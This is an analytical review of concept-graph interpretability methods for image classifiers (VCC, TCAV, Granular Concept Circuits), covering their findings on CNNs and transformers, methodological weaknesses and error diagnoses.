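The GoogLeNet graph for the class "jay" covers three layers. The first has three concepts, which represent colours and bird parts. Kowal and colleagues recognised four concepts in the second: tree branches, green leaves, and two kinds of bird part. The last layer has two bird concepts and two background concepts. The background concepts draw only on branches and leaves, while the bird concepts draw on the bird parts as well. All four concepts in this layer link strongly to the class.

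The links from branches to birds may appear because GoogLeNet treats a branch as evidence of a perching bird, or because jays sit on branches so often that the CAV for branches overlaps with the one for birds. Pasting jays onto other backgrounds would help distinguish between these explanations.

The last layer has two bird concepts, one of blue jays and one of other jays, although the class label covers both. But k-means could have split them by colour alone. Since both concepts feed the same class, the graph doesn't show that the network uses the distinction.

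### Four measures of a graph

To compare networks, Kowal and colleagues reduced each graph to four numbers per layer:

- the number of concepts
- the branching factor, which they describe as the extent to which the representation is distributed
- the mean weight of the links
- the variance of those weights, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Weights of 0.6 and 1.0, for example, have a variance of 0.04.

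The table gives the first three for two versions of ResNet50, averaged over classes. One learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other is part of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP has no built-in class logits, so Kowal and colleagues used its score for how well an image matches the sentence "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

| Layer | Concepts: ImageNet | Concepts: CLIP | Branching: ImageNet | Branching: CLIP | Mean weight: ImageNet | Mean weight: CLIP |
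|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 0.414 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.917 | 0.634 |

Kowal and colleagues give no formula for the branching factor, but it seems to be the average number of links into each node of the next layer. A concept at layer 4 has only one outgoing link, to the class, so a value of 2.9 there can't be the average number of outgoing links.

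If the branching factor is the average number of links a concept receives from the previous layer, it depends heavily on the number of concepts in that layer. In the ImageNet network, it falls from 5.5 to 2.8 over the first three layers, while the number of concepts falls from 10.4 to 5.1. At each of these layers, a concept in the next layer receives links from 52% to 62% of the available concepts. The network's later concepts have fewer inputs mostly because there are fewer concepts that could link to them.

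### Convolutional networks and transformers

The first study used four-layer graphs for 50 ImageNet classes in three CNNs (VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetv3) and two transformers (ViT-b and MViT, which processes an image at several resolutions). In all five networks, early layers had many weakly linked concepts and late layers had a few strongly linked ones. The branching factor declined steadily in the CNNs but stayed level in the transformers until the last layer, where every network converged to about two concepts. Kowal and colleagues interpret these as the object and its background.

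The weights of the final links, from the last layer to the class, varied more in the transformers. Kowal and colleagues conclude that transformers are better at distinguishing important concepts from unimportant ones, and suggest that this may explain their higher accuracy. In the tow-truck graphs, over half of ResNet50's late concepts showed mainly background, while only one of MViT's did.

The second study used graphs of every layer for ten classes, mainly in VGG16, MobileNetv3 and MViT. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, at 30–40% of the network's depth, then again fell to about two. The branching factor ranged from 5 to 15 before it also fell to about two.

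Kowal and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 trained in different ways. One ResNet50 learned without labels through SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. Other versions learned from Stylized ImageNet, in which the photographs have the textures of paintings. These networks had fewer low-level concepts than the originals. Kowal and colleagues think this is because SimCLR randomly shifts colours and stylisation disrupts textures, making colour and texture less reliable as cues.

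That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't seem to apply to self-supervised networks in general. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared three vision transformers using cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce part of the first one's computation with only a few features active at a time, which lets researchers read links between features from its weights. In DINO, which also learns without labels and with random colour shifts, they found strong links between shallow and middle layers, with a focus on colours and textures, so random colour shifts evidently don't stop a network from relying on colour. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier result, which concerns the number of concepts rather than the strength of links and comes from a network of a different design.

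### How much of the pattern comes from the method

The concept counts are the least secure of these findings. VCC caps each layer at 25 clusters, so a layer with 40 distinct concepts could never show more than 25, and a peak of 20 is already close to that limit. The minimum cluster size also lowers the count in the last layers.

Selecting more layers cuts the images into more segments, which probably helps explain why the all-layer graphs peak at about 20 concepts while neither network in the table averages more than 11.1. One could test how much of the curve reflects the network by shuffling the activations among segments, separately for each channel, and recounting the surviving clusters. If the count still fell to two, the fall would not be evidence about objects and backgrounds. Two is also only an average, and the "jay" graph has four concepts at its last layer.

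The two studies also differ on whether links get stronger with depth. The first concluded that they do, but in the second, VGG16's average weights decreased in later layers, MobileNetv3's dropped sharply before the last layer, and MViT's stayed level. A possible reason, based on the table, is that weights between layers don't rise steadily in the ImageNet-trained ResNet50, and the jump to 0.917 at the final link may only reflect the switch from ITCAV to TCAV.

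For the final link in ResNet50, the TCAV score for any one CAV is exactly 1 or 0. After the last selected layer, the network only averages each channel over the image and computes a weighted sum for each class. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved in *E-TCAV* that in such a case the gradient of the logit is the same for every image, and so is its dot product with a CAV. This means that either every image counts as positive or none does.

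An average of 0.917 therefore means that most CAVs pointed in a direction that raises the logit, not that the concepts helped with about 92% of images. ResNet50 could depend heavily on the truck and barely on the road, and both links would still have a weight of 1. So low variance in its final links is poor evidence that it depends on the concepts equally.

This also complicates the comparison with CLIP. Kowal and colleagues suggest that CLIP's final weight is lower, at 0.634, because the ImageNet network combines concepts less at the end and relies directly on both object and background. But CLIP's version of ResNet50 ends with an attention layer instead of averaging, so its scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The lower weight may come from the attention layer as much as from the training. The smaller differences in the table, such as 10.4 against 11.1 concepts, are hard to interpret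 because the paper doesn't report how much the values vary between classes.

TCAV may also work less well on transformers. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained each of 16 networks to detect one known skin feature, then checked whether TCAV ranked that feature first. TCAV passed the test for 11 of 12 ResNet-50 networks but none of the four vision transformers. If it is similarly unreliable on ViT-b and MViT, the more varied final links in those two models could partly be measurement error.

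Even two copies of the same design, trained from different random starting points, had TCAV profiles with an average correlation of only 0.32. Averages over 50 classes should be steadier, but a comparison of designs still needs several trained copies of each. Kowal and colleagues did not test the suggestion about accuracy. Comparing five networks that differ in many other ways could not settle it, but comparing transformers of varying accuracy might.

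### Diagnosing two errors

Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine mistakes. In one example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They built a graph for each of the two classes and cut the photograph into segments at each layer. They then matched each segment to the concept with the nearest centroid in either graph.

Most segments of the tricycle photograph were closer to rickshaw concepts. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and the tricycle's collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from layer 2 to layer 4. The photograph also lacked things typical of the tricycle class, such as children. In the second example, ResNet50 classified a church as a vault. The door matched a church concept, while the cement frame around it matched vault concepts at the same three layers. Sky and columns, which appear in the church graph,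 were missing.

Both explanations are believable and more specific than a heatmap over the hood or the door frame. But the matching uses only the nodes, not the link weights. An analyst could get the same matches from a separate list of concepts for each layer, so these examples don't support the new part of VCC.

The graphs don't establish why ResNet50 misclassified the tricycle. ResNet50 classified it as a rickshaw, so its late activations would be expected to resemble those for rickshaws. Kowal and colleagues did not check whether the hood also matches a rickshaw concept in photographs of tricycles that ResNet50 classifies correctly. They also did not cover the hood, or subtract the matching centroid from the activations, to see whether the classification changed. In the text, they write only that these concepts "may cause the error", but in the caption they write that the model "incorrectly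 focused heavily" on the hood.

In *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, a doctoral thesis that includes the VCC work, Kowal (2025) acknowledges that the graphs don't help with some errors, because the concepts are hard to interpret, the nearest concept doesn't belong to the wrong class, or the path strengths are too noisy to trace. Kowal doesn't say how often this happens, and calls VCC a "proof-of-concept" that still needs robust causal validation and experiments with human participants. Kowal also reports that path strength accounted for 66% of the variation in the logit sum in VGG16 and 48% in ViT-b.

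### Linking neurons instead of directions

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, objected that VCC's concepts don't correspond to components of the network, which makes it hard to say where a concept arises. Their method links individual neurons, by which they mean channels in a CNN and hidden dimensions in a transformer. It explains a single image instead of a class:

1. It selects as starting points the neurons whose activation for this image is in the top 1% across the dataset.
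2. It sets one of them to zero and measures how far each neuron in the next layer drops. Each drop, divided by the total, is a sensitivity score. If one neuron drops by 2 and the others by 8 altogether, its score is 0.2.
3. It compares the images that most strongly activate the two neurons. The share that they have in common is a second score, meant to exclude links between unrelated concepts.
4. It links neurons that pass a threshold on both scores, then repeats the process from the newly linked neurons until it finds no more links.

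Each starting point yields a circuit. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. The method excludes neurons whose activation rises when the source is inactive, so it leaves out suppression.

Across 100 ImageNet photographs and four CNNs, removing the neurons in the circuits lowered the logit by 8.60 on average, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35. Removing neurons outside the circuits did less damage than removing random ones. In three transformers, removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.81.

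As in VCC's suppression test, the control is weak. The circuits start from unusually active neurons, and silencing those would probably do more damage than silencing random ones, whatever the neurons represent. Kwon and colleagues also tested the links in ResNet50's last block. Removing the highest-scoring links first steadily reduced performance, although performance fell slightly faster with a rival method based on gradients.

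Kwon and colleagues also went further than Kowal and colleagues in diagnosing an error. ResNet50 had classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues extracted the circuits from the last block and either silenced each one or doubled its activations. Of the circuits they silenced, one that responded to soccer balls produced the largest gain in the schipperke logit. Of those they doubled, a circuit for black objects had the largest effect. The first result is evidence that the soccer-ball circuit contributed to the error, though they don't report whether silencing it changed the network's answer.

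In a study with 33 people, 70% (about 23) agreed that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC. The question combined two qualities, and a method might have one without the other. A graph for one photograph also has an advantage over a graph for a whole class when people judge how well it suits that photograph. The result is a reason to take the circuits seriously as explanations for people, but it doesn't show which method describes the network more accurately.

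Kowal and colleagues had already avoided single neurons because of superposition, and criticised an earlier graph of CNN filters for ignoring it. The same problem affects the schipperke experiment, because silencing a neuron removes everything it encodes, including anything not visible in the images that activate it most. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in complex models often have several meanings, and relax their second threshold to avoid losing valid links. Neurons have the advantage that they can be switched off exactly, while a VCC centroid is only an estimate of a direction.

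Researchers can also intervene on directions. Chen and colleagues did so in a CLIP transformer whose classifier relied on backgrounds to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They found the transcoder features active in images with water and in images with land, kept those common to both, and replaced the rest with their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. When they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active features, accuracy on those waterbirds on land fell to 22%.
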